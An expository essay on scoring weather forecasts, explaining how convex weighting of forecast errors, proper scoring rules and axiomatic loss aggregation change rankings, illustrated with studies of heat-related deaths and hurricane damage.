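# Weighting large forecast errors more heavily than small ones, with weather warnings as the main case

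## Why adding up forecast errors can hide a disaster

A forecast is a statement about something not yet known, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, the chance of a storm tonight, or the level of a river on Friday. Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what then happened. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which maintains a public guide to the methods, says this is usually done to see whether forecasts are improving, to discover what goes wrong in them, and to find out which of two systems does better.

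All of these require a number for how good a set of forecasts was. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people could not agree on a scale of goodness.

A yearly average of forecast errors mostly reflects ordinary days, when a slightly wrong forecast does almost no harm. It can hide a badly wrong forecast of a rare flood or windstorm, even though that error can lead to deaths. Part of the difficulty is deciding how much such an error should count.

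### Two forecasters over ten days

Suppose two people forecast the daily maximum temperature for the same ten days. Forecaster A is wrong by 3 degrees every day. Forecaster B is wrong by 1 degree on nine days and by 15 degrees on the tenth.

A forecast's error is the difference between the forecast and the observation. To judge the forecasters, we first turn each error into a loss, a number that measures how bad the forecast was, with zero for a perfect forecast. The simplest loss is the size of the error, ignoring whether the forecast was too warm or too cold. Each forecaster then has ten losses, which we combine into one number using a rule called the aggregation, usually the sum or the average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that people in practice rank competing forecast procedures by the average.

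Here is what several aggregations give for the same two records:

| Aggregation | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the losses | 30 | 24 | B |
| Average loss | 3.0 | 2.4 | B |
| Root of the summed squares | 9.5 | 15.3 | A |
| Root mean square error | 3.0 | 4.8 | A |
| Largest single loss | 3 | 15 | A |

B has the smaller total error. It beats A by 2 degrees on each of nine days, which gives it an 18-degree lead, so A would have the smaller total only if B's error on the tenth day exceeded 21 degrees. If we square the errors before adding them, A has the smaller total whenever B's tenth error exceeds 9 degrees.

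Adding up errors is the right rule for someone to whom every degree of error does the same harm, whichever day it falls on. Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Aggregating Algorithm and Axiomatic Loss Aggregation*, call it a deliberate choice that makes every loss equally important, and they propose alternatives for people who would not choose it. Their paper, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in September 2025, concerns programs that combine the predictions of several forecasters. Weather is their motivating example and the source of the data for their experiment. They argue that slight mispredictions of the weather do little harm, while catastrophic ones matter a great deal because a weather warning may depend on them.

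In 1970, Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy published a paper on nonlinear attitudes to forecast scores in the Journal of Applied Meteorology. They found that such attitudes can lead a forecaster to state distorted probabilities, as Bickel (2007) recounts in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*.

Squaring errors is also standard practice in weather verification, where a common measure is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)* recommends it when large errors are particularly undesirable, and suggests reading it alongside the plain average of the error sizes. The root mean square error is never smaller than that average, and the gap widens as the individual errors become more uneven. For A both numbers are 3.0. For B they are 4.8 and 2.4, which is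 enough to show that B had an unusually large error on at least one day. This check is easy to do and doesn't require deciding how much harm a 15-degree error does.

A single figure can't do that, though people often ask for one. MetEd's *Introduction to Verification of Hydrologic Forecasts*, a training course on river and flood forecasting, compares relying on one to describing a house by its price alone.

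### Convex functions

Squaring changes the ranking because the square is a convex function. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. In symbols, u is convex if

u((1 − λ)a + λb) ≤ (1 − λ)u(a) + λu(b)

for any two values a and b and any λ between 0 and 1. For losses, the useful consequence is about steps. When the graph of u curves upwards, each further unit of loss adds more than the unit before it. Under the square, going from a loss of 0 to a loss of 1 adds 1 to the total, and going from 14 to 15 adds 29. (A straight line also satisfies the inequality, but all its steps are equal, which is why the plain sum gives large losses no extra weight.)

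Before adding the losses, we apply a function u to each one, which we call the generator. It has to increase, so that a worse forecast never scores better, and u(0) has to be 0, so that a perfect forecast adds nothing. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues show that a short list of reasonable requirements leads to aggregations of this form, which they call quasi-sums. Convex weighting of losses means aggregation with a generator that curves upwards. It differs from a "convex combination", which is a weighted average of several forecasts.

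A generator can also be concave, like the square root, so that each further unit of loss adds less than the last. Applied to the ten days, the square root gives A a total of 17.3 and B a total of 12.9, so B wins by a larger proportion than it does under the sum. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues associate convex generators with people who want to avoid risk and concave ones with people who accept it. Someone who uses a concave generator accepts the occasional terrible day in return for many excellent ones, which might suit a person who bets small amounts on the temperature but would be a strange policy for a flood service.

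### Large error, severe outcome or costly mistake

"Weight catastrophes more" can mean giving more weight to forecasts with a large error, to days with a severe outcome, or to one kind of mistake over another. People easily confuse these meanings because a famous forecasting failure tends to involve all three. When forecasts involve only one or two, the same record can be rated differently depending on which meaning is used.

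A larger forecast error doesn't always have worse consequences. On an April day the forecast is 12 degrees and the temperature reaches 20. On a July day the forecast is 37 and the temperature reaches 41. The April error is twice as large, but its main consequence is that people carried coats they didn't need. The July error came during a dangerous heatwave, and hospitals may have prepared for less heat than they got. Weighting errors by the severity of the outcome, rather than by their size, therefore makes July the worse forecast instead of April.

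The kind of mistake matters once somebody has to use a forecast to decide whether to issue a warning. A miss is a harmful event that happens without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning that no harmful event follows.

Suppose a weather service warns the public whenever it expects gusts above 90 km/h. On Monday it forecasts 130, issues a warning, and the gusts reach 150. On Thursday it forecasts 80, issues no warning, and the gusts reach 100. Both forecasts were 20 km/h too low. If errors are weighted by severity, Monday's counts more, because that storm was far more destructive. Thursday's counts more if they are weighted by the kind of mistake, because the service missed Thursday's gusts but had warned people on Monday.

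A small error can also do more harm than a large one if it leads to a missed warning. Suppose a service warns of heavy rain when it expects more than 50 mm. In one case it forecasts 90 mm and 45 mm falls, a false alarm with an error of 45 mm. In another it forecasts 45 mm and 55 mm falls, a miss with an error of 10 mm. Squaring the errors gives the false alarm about twenty times as much weight as the miss, but the miss is the worse mistake if an unwarned flood costs ten times as much as an unnecessary warning.

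This last conflict arises in forecasting fog at airports. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research uses that example to explain that when a missed event is very costly, deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified, even if it causes many false alarms. It adds that scores based on squared errors penalise such forecasts harshly. The squaring that exposed forecaster B would therefore count against a cautious airport forecaster who was doing the job well. Squaring also removes the sign of an error. Environment Canada's *What is Root Mean Square Error?* notes that the resulting number does not indicate the direction of the errors, and direction usually distinguishes a miss from a false alarm.

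The working group's guide gives invented figures for a year of daily rain forecasts, with 82 hits (rain forecast, rain fell), 23 misses, 38 false alarms, and 222 correct forecasts of a dry day. The forecaster was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. Suppose a second, more cautious forecaster has 10 fewer misses but 40 more false alarms. Mistakes rise from 61 to 91, and the share of correct forecasts falls to 75%. But if a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does ten, total harm falls from 268 units to 208. For anyone to whom misses are that much worse, the cautious forecaster is better despite being right less often.

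The share of correct forecasts is also misleading when the event is rare, because the common category dominates it. Even in the rain example, someone who forecast a dry day every day of the year would be right 71% of the time. The same guide warns that pooling many forecasts into one figure can bias it towards the most common conditions, such as days with no severe weather. It suggests grouping similar cases, by season or by the intensity of what happened, provided that each group has enough cases to be trustworthy, which is hard to achieve for catastrophes.

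A convex generator acts only on the loss. If the loss is the size of a temperature error, convex weighting gives extra weight to large temperature errors, whatever the person who chose it intended. Severity and the kind of mistake affect the weighting only if the loss itself reflects them, for instance by being 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. This matters for the argument from weather warnings in Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues' paper. The harm they describe comes from failed warnings, but their method gives extra weight to large losses of any origin. It gives extra weight to failed warnings only if the chosen loss is large when a warning fails.

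### Forecasts that state a probability

So far each forecast has been a single value or a yes or no. Many weather forecasts instead give a probability, such as a 10% chance of a storm. The error of such a forecast isn't obvious, because 10% is neither exactly right if no storm comes nor exactly wrong if one does.

A long record of forecasts can be checked for calibration, which means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a forecaster gave a storm a 10% chance on 200 days, about 20 of those days should have had one. Anyone who acts on the stated probabilities relies on their calibration. For example, a port that closes whenever the chance of a storm reaches 10% has a sensible plan only if storms occur on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance.

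Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If storms come on 10% of days, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a storm every day is calibrated, but those forecasts don't help a port decide which days to close. Gneiting and Raftery therefore say forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, where a sharp forecast is one that concentrates the probability on few outcomes.

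We also need a loss for each individual forecast. The natural candidate, the distance between the stated probability p and the outcome o, fails because it can reward a forecaster for denying a risk that she believes in. Let o be 1 if the storm comes and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose she believes that the chance of a storm is 30%. If she says 30%, her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she says 0%, it is only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30.

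A proper scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the probability they believe, so they have no incentive to state a different one. The rule is strictly proper if every other probability gives a higher expected loss. Two strictly proper rules are in wide use.

The Brier score, which goes back to Brier's paper of 1950, squares the distance:

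Brier score = (p − o)²

If the forecaster gave a storm 10% and it came, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The forecaster who believes in a 30% chance now has an expected loss of 0.21 if she says so, and of 0.25 if she says either 10% or 50%. Honesty pays. (Published figures for the Brier score don't always use the same scale. Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared distances for "storm" and "no storm", which doubles the number, and they put a minus sign in front because they treat scores as rewards.)

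The log loss looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes its natural logarithm with the sign reversed:

log loss = −ln(probability given to the outcome that occurred)

For the same 10% forecast and the same storm, it is −ln(0.1) = 2.30.

The two rules differ most on the forecasts that matter here, those that gave a disaster almost no chance. If the forecaster had given the storm 1% instead of 10%, the Brier score would rise from 0.81 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log loss would double to 4.61, and it has no maximum. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens has an infinite loss, which no number of good forecasts can offset. The choice between the rules therefore partly determines how heavily the worst forecasts count, even before anyone picks a generator.

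## Finding out what forecast errors cost

A convex generator gives large losses extra weight on the assumption that they do disproportionate harm. Whether they do is partly a question of fact, which anyone can check where there are records of the forecasts, the weather that followed, and the harm.

To measure the harm done by forecast errors, we have to compare days with the same weather and different forecasts, because bad forecasts and bad weather tend to come together. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, find that errors in forecasts of hurricane winds grow with the intensity of the storm. If we simply compared days with large errors to days with small ones, we would attribute to the forecast damage that the wind would have done anyway. Suppose instead that two July days both reached 33 degrees, and forecasters had expected 33 on one and 30 on the other.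 The average difference in deaths over many such pairs shows how many deaths a three-degree error causes.

Looking only at the worst days is also misleading. In *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, Shrader, Thies and colleagues (2026) point out that the hottest days tend to be hotter than forecast. The average forecast for those days is therefore too cool, even though the forecasts are unbiased overall. Earlier estimates of deaths from heat ignored forecasts, so they mixed the effect of the heat itself with the effect of its being unexpected.

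### Deaths and temperature forecasts in the United States

*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) compares days in this way across the continental United States. It matches every death recorded between April 2005 and July 2017, by county and day, with the actual temperature and the National Weather Service's forecast from one day ahead. The data cover 13.6 million county-days, with an average of about 2.2 deaths per 100,000 people per day.

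The forecasts were good, with an average error close to zero and a standard deviation, which measures the spread of the errors, of just over 1°C. They predicted the average of each day's highest and lowest temperatures, so a "hot" day in the study, with an average above 30°C, is a day of severe heat.

For each range of forecast temperature, the researchers fitted two straight lines to the death rate, one for forecasts that were too cold and one for forecasts that were too hot. They didn't fit a single U-shaped curve for this test because doing so can produce a U where none exists. They also added up the effects over six days, because heat can kill people who would have died later that week anyway, and counting only one day's deaths would wrongly include these as extra deaths. In the *Appendix for Fatal Errors*, they tracked the effect for two weeks and found that it builds up over the first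 few days and then holds steady.

They controlled for the actual temperature, in bands of 5 degrees, and for whether rainfall was above the county's median. They also removed the effects of anything that affected the whole country on a given date, such as a public holiday, and each county's usual death rate for the time of year, including its trend. This leaves the variation in forecast errors within one county and season.

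The researchers assume that this variation is as good as random. This is plausible because forecasters have already used what they know, and the error is what remains. The assumption would fail if another condition that day, such as humidity, both made the forecast less accurate and caused deaths. To check this, they added humidity, wind, air pollution, rain forecasts and official heat warnings to the analysis one after another, and the estimates changed little.

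The table gives the extra deaths per 100,000 people for each further degree of error, with standard errors in brackets.

| Forecast temperature (daily average) | Forecast too cold | Forecast too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | −0.005 (0.006) | 0.013 (0.005) |
| 0 to 15°C | 0.007 (0.004) | 0.004 (0.004) |
| 15 to 30°C | 0.013 (0.005) | 0.002 (0.003) |
| Above 30°C | 0.073 (0.029) | 0.002 (0.014) |

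Forecasts that were too mild led to more deaths. In severe heat, each degree by which the forecast was too low added 0.073 deaths per 100,000, about 3% of the normal daily rate. Forecasts that were too high made no detectable difference. Below freezing the pattern reversed, and deaths rose when the forecast was too warm. There was no sign that exaggerated forecasts saved lives by making people more careful.

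The separate estimates for too-cold and too-hot forecasts are less certain than their average. When the researchers held the actual temperature constant in 1-degree bands instead of 5-degree bands, the effect of too-cold forecasts in severe heat shrank and the effect of too-hot ones grew, while the average stayed the same. Still, Shrader and colleagues found the same asymmetry on the hottest and coldest days in their 2026 study, which uses a different statistical model.

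For a given actual temperature, a forecast can affect deaths only by changing what people do. Shrader and colleagues found that on days forecast to be above 30°C, each further degree in the forecast cut leisure time by 40 minutes, mostly replaced by work around the home, and raised household electricity use by 0.14%. In an interview for Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), Shrader gives the example of someone who plans to garden or play sports on a day that turns out dangerously hot. Health workers also need notice to visit vulnerable people. His co-author Stephan Thies adds that people who come to rely on very accurate forecasts might suffer more on the one day the forecast is wrong, though nobody yet knows whether they will.

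### From the curve to the number of lives

To turn these results into lives saved, Shrader and colleagues use a short argument about averages. Let h(e) be the risk of death on a day with a given actual temperature when the forecast error is e, where e is negative if the forecast was too cold. For small errors,

h(e) ≈ h(0) + h′(0)e + ½h″(0)e²

Here h′(0) is the slope of the risk curve at a perfect forecast, and h″(0) is its curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. Now average over many days. The middle term drops out because the errors average about zero, and the average of e² is the variance of the errors, σ². So

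average risk ≈ h(0) + ½h″(0)σ²

The last term is the net harm from forecast errors. If the curvature is zero, the benefit of errors in one direction offsets the harm of errors in the other, so better forecasts save no lives. If the curvature is positive, every reduction in the spread of the errors saves lives. Halving their standard deviation removes three quarters of the term, because the term is proportional to the variance.

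For days forecast to average between 15 and 30°C, the researchers estimate the curvature at 0.0055 and the standard deviation at 1.03 degrees, so the term is ½ × 0.0055 × 1.03², or about 0.0029 deaths per 100,000 people per day. Over 188 such days a year and 310 million people, that is about 1,700 deaths. Three quarters of that is 1,275, which differs from the published figure of 1,291 because of rounding.

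Adding the other temperature ranges gives 2,243 lives a year, the source of the study's headline figure of 2,200. The standard error is 633, so anything from about 1,000 to 3,500 is consistent with the data. An earlier version of *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2022) put the figure at 1,700. The 2026 study by Shrader and colleagues projects that if forecasts improve as fast as the median expert expects, they would cut deaths from heat by 18% by 2100.

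(The 2023 paper also has a figure of 5,400 lives for forecasts with a 1-degree smaller standard deviation. That is the rate at which the first small improvement saves lives, multiplied up to a whole degree. The standard deviation is only 1.15 degrees to begin with, and by the same formula all the errors together cost about 3,000 lives a year.)

Ordinary weather accounts for most of the 2,243 lives. Days forecast to be above 30°C contribute only 46, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Errors on such days are the most dangerous, but there are only six such days a year and their forecasts are already the most accurate. More than nine tenths of the total comes from days between 0 and 30°C, when each error adds very little risk but affects a great many people. A service that concentrated on the rare extremes would neglect most of the deaths that the researchers attribute to forecast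 errors. The estimate of 790 lives for cool days is less certain, because the 2026 study finds no significant effect of errors at moderate temperatures.

Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a cost. The researchers value each life at $9.5 million, a figure from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which makes the lives saved worth $21 billion a year. But people who respond to a forecast give up things they wanted to do and pay for electricity. After accounting for these costs, the researchers estimate that people would pay $2.1 billion a year for the same improvement, about a tenth as much.

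### Why the curve depends on people's precautions

Shrader and colleagues show that whether the risk curve bends upwards depends on the kind of precautions people take.

Some precautions suit particular weather, such as a coat that is right for 0 degrees but wrong for 15. The researchers call these precautions "appropriate". In the simplest version of this case, the risk is proportional to the squared gap between the actual temperature and the temperature people prepared for. On a day that reaches 30 degrees, preparing for 28 is as bad as preparing for 32. Errors in either direction do harm, so a smaller spread of errors saves lives.

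Other precautions, which the researchers call "protective", keep reducing risk as people take more of them, like extra rows of sandbags. Suppose the risk is 12 units after a correct forecast, and each further row removes one unit. If the forecast is too mild, people lay two fewer rows and the risk is 14. If it is too extreme, they lay two more and the risk is 10. The average is still 12, so more accurate forecasts wouldn't reduce it.

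They test for convexity by checking whether the two slopes in each row of the table add up to more than zero. They could reject a sum of zero or less at the 5% level in the three ranges above freezing, but not below it, where the evidence is too weak (p = 0.35). They conclude that precautions are mostly of the kind that suits the weather. This also helps explain why exaggerated forecasts don't save lives. If precautions take little money or effort, people who value their lives highly will already do nearly everything that would help if the forecast came true. Preparing for worse weather than forecast would then add little protection, while preparing for milder weather would leave them exposed.

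### What the mortality study leaves open

In this study, "convex" describes how risk changes with the signed error, from far too cold to far too hot. A generator is applied to the loss, which is usually the size of the error with the sign removed. Risk can be convex in the signed error without rising faster as the size of the error grows. For example, if every degree of error does the same harm in both directions, the graph of risk against the signed error is a V, which is convex. This corresponds to adding up the error sizes, with no extra weight for large errors.

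The two straight lines can't show whether a 4-degree error is worse than two 2-degree errors, because a straight line gives each further degree the same effect. The formula for lives saved instead uses a quadratic curve, in which each further degree does more harm than the last. With that curve, halving the spread removes three quarters of the harm, while with a V-shaped curve it would remove half. The researchers report a similar number of lives saved with either shape. That is reassuring about the 2,200, but it also means that these data don't show which shape is right.

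They also capped the most extreme forecast errors so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the results. This is sensible when estimating a typical effect, but it means we can learn little from the study about the very largest errors.

So the study is good evidence that forecast errors cause deaths and that the direction of an error matters. For temperature forecasts, it supports a loss function that penalizes a forecast of 30 on a 35-degree day more than a forecast of 40. It is much weaker evidence for squaring that loss or giving large errors extra weight in some other way.

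### Hurricanes

Hurricanes provide more direct evidence that harm accelerates, but two curves are easy to confuse here. A damage curve shows how much destruction comes with a given wind speed. The other curve shows how much destruction is added when people prepare for the wrong wind speed. They differ because a very strong hurricane does enormous damage even when the forecast is perfect.

Wind damage rises steeply with wind speed. The pressure of wind on a wall rises with the square of its speed, so a wind of 60 metres per second (m/s) presses four times as hard as one of 30, and most buildings withstand weaker winds with little damage. Officials seem to plan on this basis. Molina and Rudik studied the Federal Emergency Management Agency's emergency protective spending, which funds measures such as evacuations and temporary levees. Forecasts of winds below 20 m/s had a negligible effect on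 this spending. A county with a forecast of 20 to 25 m/s received about $4 million more than one with a forecast of almost no wind, and a county with a forecast above 30 m/s received $36 million more. However, flooding causes about 60% of hurricane damage, according to estimates that Molina and Rudik cite.

To measure the cost of errors, Molina and Rudik used all 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. They reconstructed each county's official wind forecasts from one to three days before landfall, then compared counties that had similar wind and rain but different forecast errors. They also controlled for fixed differences between counties and for anything that affected a whole state during one storm.

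The study sorted the errors into bands and estimated the damage for each band separately, rather than fitting a line or a curve, so the results can take any shape. Compared with a nearly correct forecast, one that was 4 to 6 m/s too low raised the damage in a county by $47 million, and one that was 8 to 10 m/s too low raised it by more than $220 million. Between the midpoints of these bands, the error grows by a factor of 1.8 and the added damage by a factor of 4.7. If the added damage rose with the square of the error, it would grow by a factor of only 3.2.

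Acceleration like this would justify a convex generator for errors in wind speed. However, the estimate for the larger errors is based on only 1.7% of the observations, so its exact size is uncertain. Federal spending on recovery accelerates much less, rising from $9 million to just over $20 million between the same two bands.

Wind forecasts that were too high again had a different effect from those that were too low. They reduced the damage, whereas temperature forecasts that were too high made no detectable difference to deaths. But they also increased spending on protection, so Molina and Rudik define the cost of a forecast as the sum of damage, recovery spending and protection spending. Their formula for the value of a better forecast has the same form as the one for deaths. A small reduction in the standard deviation σ saves money at a rate of 2σβ, where β is the extra damage for each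 unit of squared error. With β at $5.5 million and an average σ of 1.4 m/s, the rate is about $15.5 million per county per hurricane for each m/s. They find this benefit only in counties where the wind reached hurricane force.

Molina and Rudik estimate that improvements in forecasting since 2007, when Congress mandated a programme to improve hurricane forecasts, have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. They released their working paper in 2024 and revised it in February 2026. Their data record (2026) lists it as an article in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

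Forecasts for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 had large errors. One to three days before landfall, forecasters expected winds of more than 25 m/s over land on the northern Gulf Coast, weakening to about 5 m/s inland. Katrina then intensified more than they expected just before it came ashore. An error in the path alone would have made the forecast winds too low along the real path and too high by a similar amount along the expected one. Because forecasters also underestimated the storm's strength, their underestimates of wind speed were much larger than their overestimates.

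Hurricane Katrina did about $110 billion of damage, in 2019 dollars, but the error in its wind forecast averaged only 1.7 m/s over all counties. Hurricane Ike, in 2008, did about $21 billion of recorded damage, and its average forecast error was 3.8 m/s. Much of the difference in damage comes from the storms themselves and the places they hit, and Molina and Rudik don't estimate how much of Katrina's damage better forecasts would have prevented. But ranking the two forecasts by average error would put Katrina's well ahead, because the average includes hundreds of counties where there was little wind to forecast.

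### Three grounds for a convex generator

One reason to weight large errors more heavily is that a weather service may score its wind forecasts in m/s, but it uses that error as a proxy for damage. If damage grows faster than the error, as it seems to when hurricane winds are underestimated, then applying a convex function to the error, which gives large errors more weight, makes the score track the damage more closely. The assumption that damage grows this way is factual and could turn out to be false.

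Harms that coincide can also overwhelm the capacity to deal with them. A region might have hospital beds for 100 heatstroke patients, and three towns that each have 40 patients after a bad forecast. Everyone gets a bed if the towns are hit on different days, but 20 people don't if all three are hit on the same day. A generator can represent this difference only if we add up each day's losses before applying it, so that we apply it to 120 when the towns are hit together. If we apply it to each town's loss separately, both cases get the same total, because every loss is 40.

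The remaining reason to weight large errors more heavily is aversion to risk. A city might prefer a certain loss of $10 million every year to a one-in-ten chance each year of losing $100 million, even though the expected loss is the same. Records of deaths and damage can't establish whether the city should have this preference, because that depends on what the city wants. Molina and Rudik's calculation leaves out risk aversion, since it assumes a decision-maker who minimises the expected total cost and would find the two options equally good.

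### Does a convex generator count the same harm twice?

The main objection to convex weighting applies when losses are already measured in lives or money. If we have measured the deaths that follow from each forecast error, those counts already include any disproportionate harm from large errors, and a convex generator would count it twice.

In an invented case, the number of deaths equals the square of the forecast error in degrees. System A is wrong by 2 degrees on each of ten days, while System B is wrong by 1 degree on nine days and by 5 degrees on the tenth.

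| | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the errors | 20 | 14 | B |
| Sum of the deaths | 40 | 34 | B |
| Sum of the squared deaths | 160 | 634 | A |

Adding up the deaths already gives B's worst day 25 times the weight of one of its good days. Squaring the deaths gives it 625 times the weight and leads us to choose the system under which six more people die, which is a mistake if all we care about is how many people die.

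Some harm may be missing from the count. Molina and Rudik, for instance, leave injuries out of their damages because they have no clear way to price them, and they warn that the records may understate losses in counties with few resources. If the missing harm grows faster than the measured harm, a convex generator would partly make up for the omission, but it's better to estimate the missing harm and add it. Suppose that on B's worst day the hospitals were full and ten more people died for lack of care. B's total is then 44 deaths, and A is better by the plain sum, with no generator needed. Harms that overwhelm capacity likewise justify a convex generator only as long as the loss leaves out their consequences.

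The double-counting objection is weaker against risk aversion, at least for money. A dollar figure measures the money lost but not how much it mattered to the person who lost it. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the more money they have, which implies that one loss of $100,000 hurts a household more than a hundred losses of $1,000 spread over a lifetime. Shrader and colleagues make this assumption about wealth in their model. Weighting large financial losses more heavily for this reason isn't double counting, because the dollar figure doesn't include the effect.

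The defender needs a different argument for lives, since the 25th person to die on one day loses as much as someone who dies alone. They could argue that 25 deaths in one town on one day are worse than 25 deaths spread across a country over a year, because a disaster can destroy a community and leave nobody to look after the survivors. Some people find this convincing, while others think a public service should save as many lives as it can. I think the second view is the better default, and that anyone who departs from it should say how many extra deaths they would accept to avoid a disaster.

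Choosing a generator settles that question, even if no one has thought about it. Squaring counts 25 deaths on one day the same as 625 deaths on separate days, and hardly anyone believes that is right. A power of 1.1 counts them the same as about 34. In the example, B is still the better system with a power of 1.1, but A is better with 1.2. When losses are already measured in lives, even a mild generator can therefore change which system a service should choose.

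## Choosing how to add up the losses

Forecaster A was wrong by 3 degrees on all ten days, while B was wrong by 1 degree on nine days and by 15 on the tenth. B is better by the sum of the losses, but A is better by the root of the summed squares and by the largest single loss. Many other aggregations are possible, since every generator gives one. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues narrow the choice by listing axioms, or properties that a reasonable aggregation should have, and proving which aggregations satisfy all of them.

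### The four axioms

In the table, S stands for the aggregation and x₁ to xₙ for the losses, none of which is negative.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A tiny change in one loss makes only a tiny change in the total | S(…, xᵢ, …) → S(…, x, …) as xᵢ → x |
| Strict monotonicity | A larger loss on any day gives a larger total | If xᵢ < xᵢ′, then S(…, xᵢ, …) < S(…, xᵢ′, …) |
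| Associativity | Grouping the losses before combining them makes no difference | S(x) = x, and S(x₁, …, xₙ) = S(S(x₁, …, xᵢ), S(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)) |
| Loss compatibility | A record of perfect forecasts has a total of zero | S(0, …, 0) = 0 |

Without continuity, a change of a hundredth of a degree in one reading could turn a good score into a terrible one. A forecaster could also get worse on some days, improve on none, and keep the same score if the rule were not strictly monotonic. The axiom about zeros excludes rules such as x + y + 1, which satisfies the other three axioms but gives a total loss of 1 even when every forecast is perfect.

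Associativity means that we can total the losses for each month, combine the twelve monthly totals, and get the same result as totaling the whole year at once. The square root of the summed squares has this property. For example, losses of 3, 4 and 12 give a total of 13. Combining 3 and 4 first gives 5, and combining 5 with 12 gives 13 again.

The average doesn't have it. The average of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, but if we first average 4 and 9 to get 6.5, and then average that with 2, we get 4.25. (This rarely matters in practice, because the average ranks two records of the same length exactly as the sum does.)

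### Why the axioms lead to a quasi-sum

Every aggregation that satisfies all four axioms is a quasi-sum. In other words, there is a continuous, increasing generator u, with u(0) = 0, such that

S(x₁, …, xₙ) = u⁻¹(u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ))

Here u⁻¹, the inverse of u, converts the total back to the scale of the original losses. With u(x) = x², forecaster A's total is 9.5 degrees, so A's ten days are as bad as one error of 9.5 degrees and nine perfect forecasts.

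The proof starts from associativity, which lets us build up any total by combining two numbers at a time. We therefore only need to know what the rule does with a pair of losses. Write x ⊕ y for the result. The mathematician Aczél proved in 1948 that if such an operation is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, it is ordinary addition on a different scale. Some function u satisfies

u(x ⊕ y) = u(x) + u(y)

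We can think of this scale as a ruler with mark 1 at a loss of 1 degree, mark 2 at 1 ⊕ 1, mark 3 at 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1, and so on. Combining mark 2 with mark 3 gives mark 5, because associativity lets us regroup the five ones. Strict monotonicity keeps the marks in order, and continuity lets us find the half-marks, the quarter-marks and eventually every point in between. The value u(x) is the position of the loss x on this ruler.

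For the root of the summed squares, marks 1, 2, 3 and 4 fall at 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2 degrees. The marks get closer together as the loss grows, so each additional degree covers more marks than the one before, which makes the generator convex.

Combining two losses of zero gives zero, so u(0) = u(0) + u(0), and therefore u(0) = 0. For longer records, we combine the running total with one new loss at a time. At each step u cancels the u⁻¹ from the step before, which leaves the sum of all the u(xᵢ) inside a single u⁻¹.

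The axioms don't tell us whether u should curve upwards or downwards. The square root satisfies them as well as the square does.

One further requirement narrows the choice a great deal. Suppose we want the total to scale with the losses, so that for any positive number c

S(cx₁, …, cxₙ) = c S(x₁, …, xₙ)

Every comparison then comes out the same whether we measure errors in degrees or in tenths of a degree. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues use another of Aczél's results, from 1955, to show that u must in that case be a power, u(x) = xᵏ for some k above 0.

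Two generators give the same quasi-sum only if one is a constant multiple of the other. Scale invariance means that u(cx) gives the same quasi-sum as u(x), so u(cx) must be u(x) times some number that depends only on c. If we choose the units of u so that u(1) = 1, that number is u(c), and u(cx) = u(c)u(x). The only continuous increasing functions with this property are powers, u(x) = x^k with k > 0, and the weighting is convex when k is greater than 1.

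### The disputed axiom

Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson (2024) called all four axioms natural in *An Axiomatic Approach to Loss Aggregation and an Adapted Aggregating Algorithm*, an earlier version of the same paper. They are more cautious in the published version, where they present the axioms as a starting point for discussion, say that associativity is arguably the most contested, and acknowledge that most of the proof depends on it.

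People who reject associativity often do so because they care about when the losses happened. A quasi-sum gives the same total regardless of the order of the losses. Someone choosing a forecaster for next year may reasonably care more about last month's errors than about errors from ten years ago.

Chernov and Zhdanov (2014), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*, study a rule for this purpose. Each day, we multiply the old total by a discount factor α, between 0 and 1, and then add the new loss:

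new total = α × old total + new loss

With α = 0.5 and losses of 8, 0 and 0, the total is 8 after the first day, 4 after the second and 2 after the third. But if we first combine the last two days into a zero and then combine the 8 with it, we get 4, because we discounted the 8 only once. The rule satisfies the other three axioms and is scale-invariant, but it isn't associative.

Chernov and Zhdanov explain the discounted total by treating each loss as a quantity of apples spoiled by a bad forecast, where the price of apples sometimes rises but never falls. The discounted total is the quantity of apples you could buy today with the money the spoiled apples were worth when they were lost. They also allow the discount factor to change over time. A weather service could leave it at 1 in most years and lower it sharply when it replaces its forecasting model, so that the old model's errors mostly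 stop counting.

Another family of rules, adaptive regret, scores a forecaster on the stretch of a fixed length where it fell furthest behind its best competitor. This suits people who need good forecasts even as conditions change. Adaptive regret isn't associative, and it isn't strictly monotonic because a slightly worse forecast outside the worst stretch leaves the score unchanged.

A flood service might object to associativity because three bad forecasts exhaust its crews if they come in one week but not if they are spread over a year. As with the hospital beds, it can still use a quasi-sum if it adds up each week's losses first.

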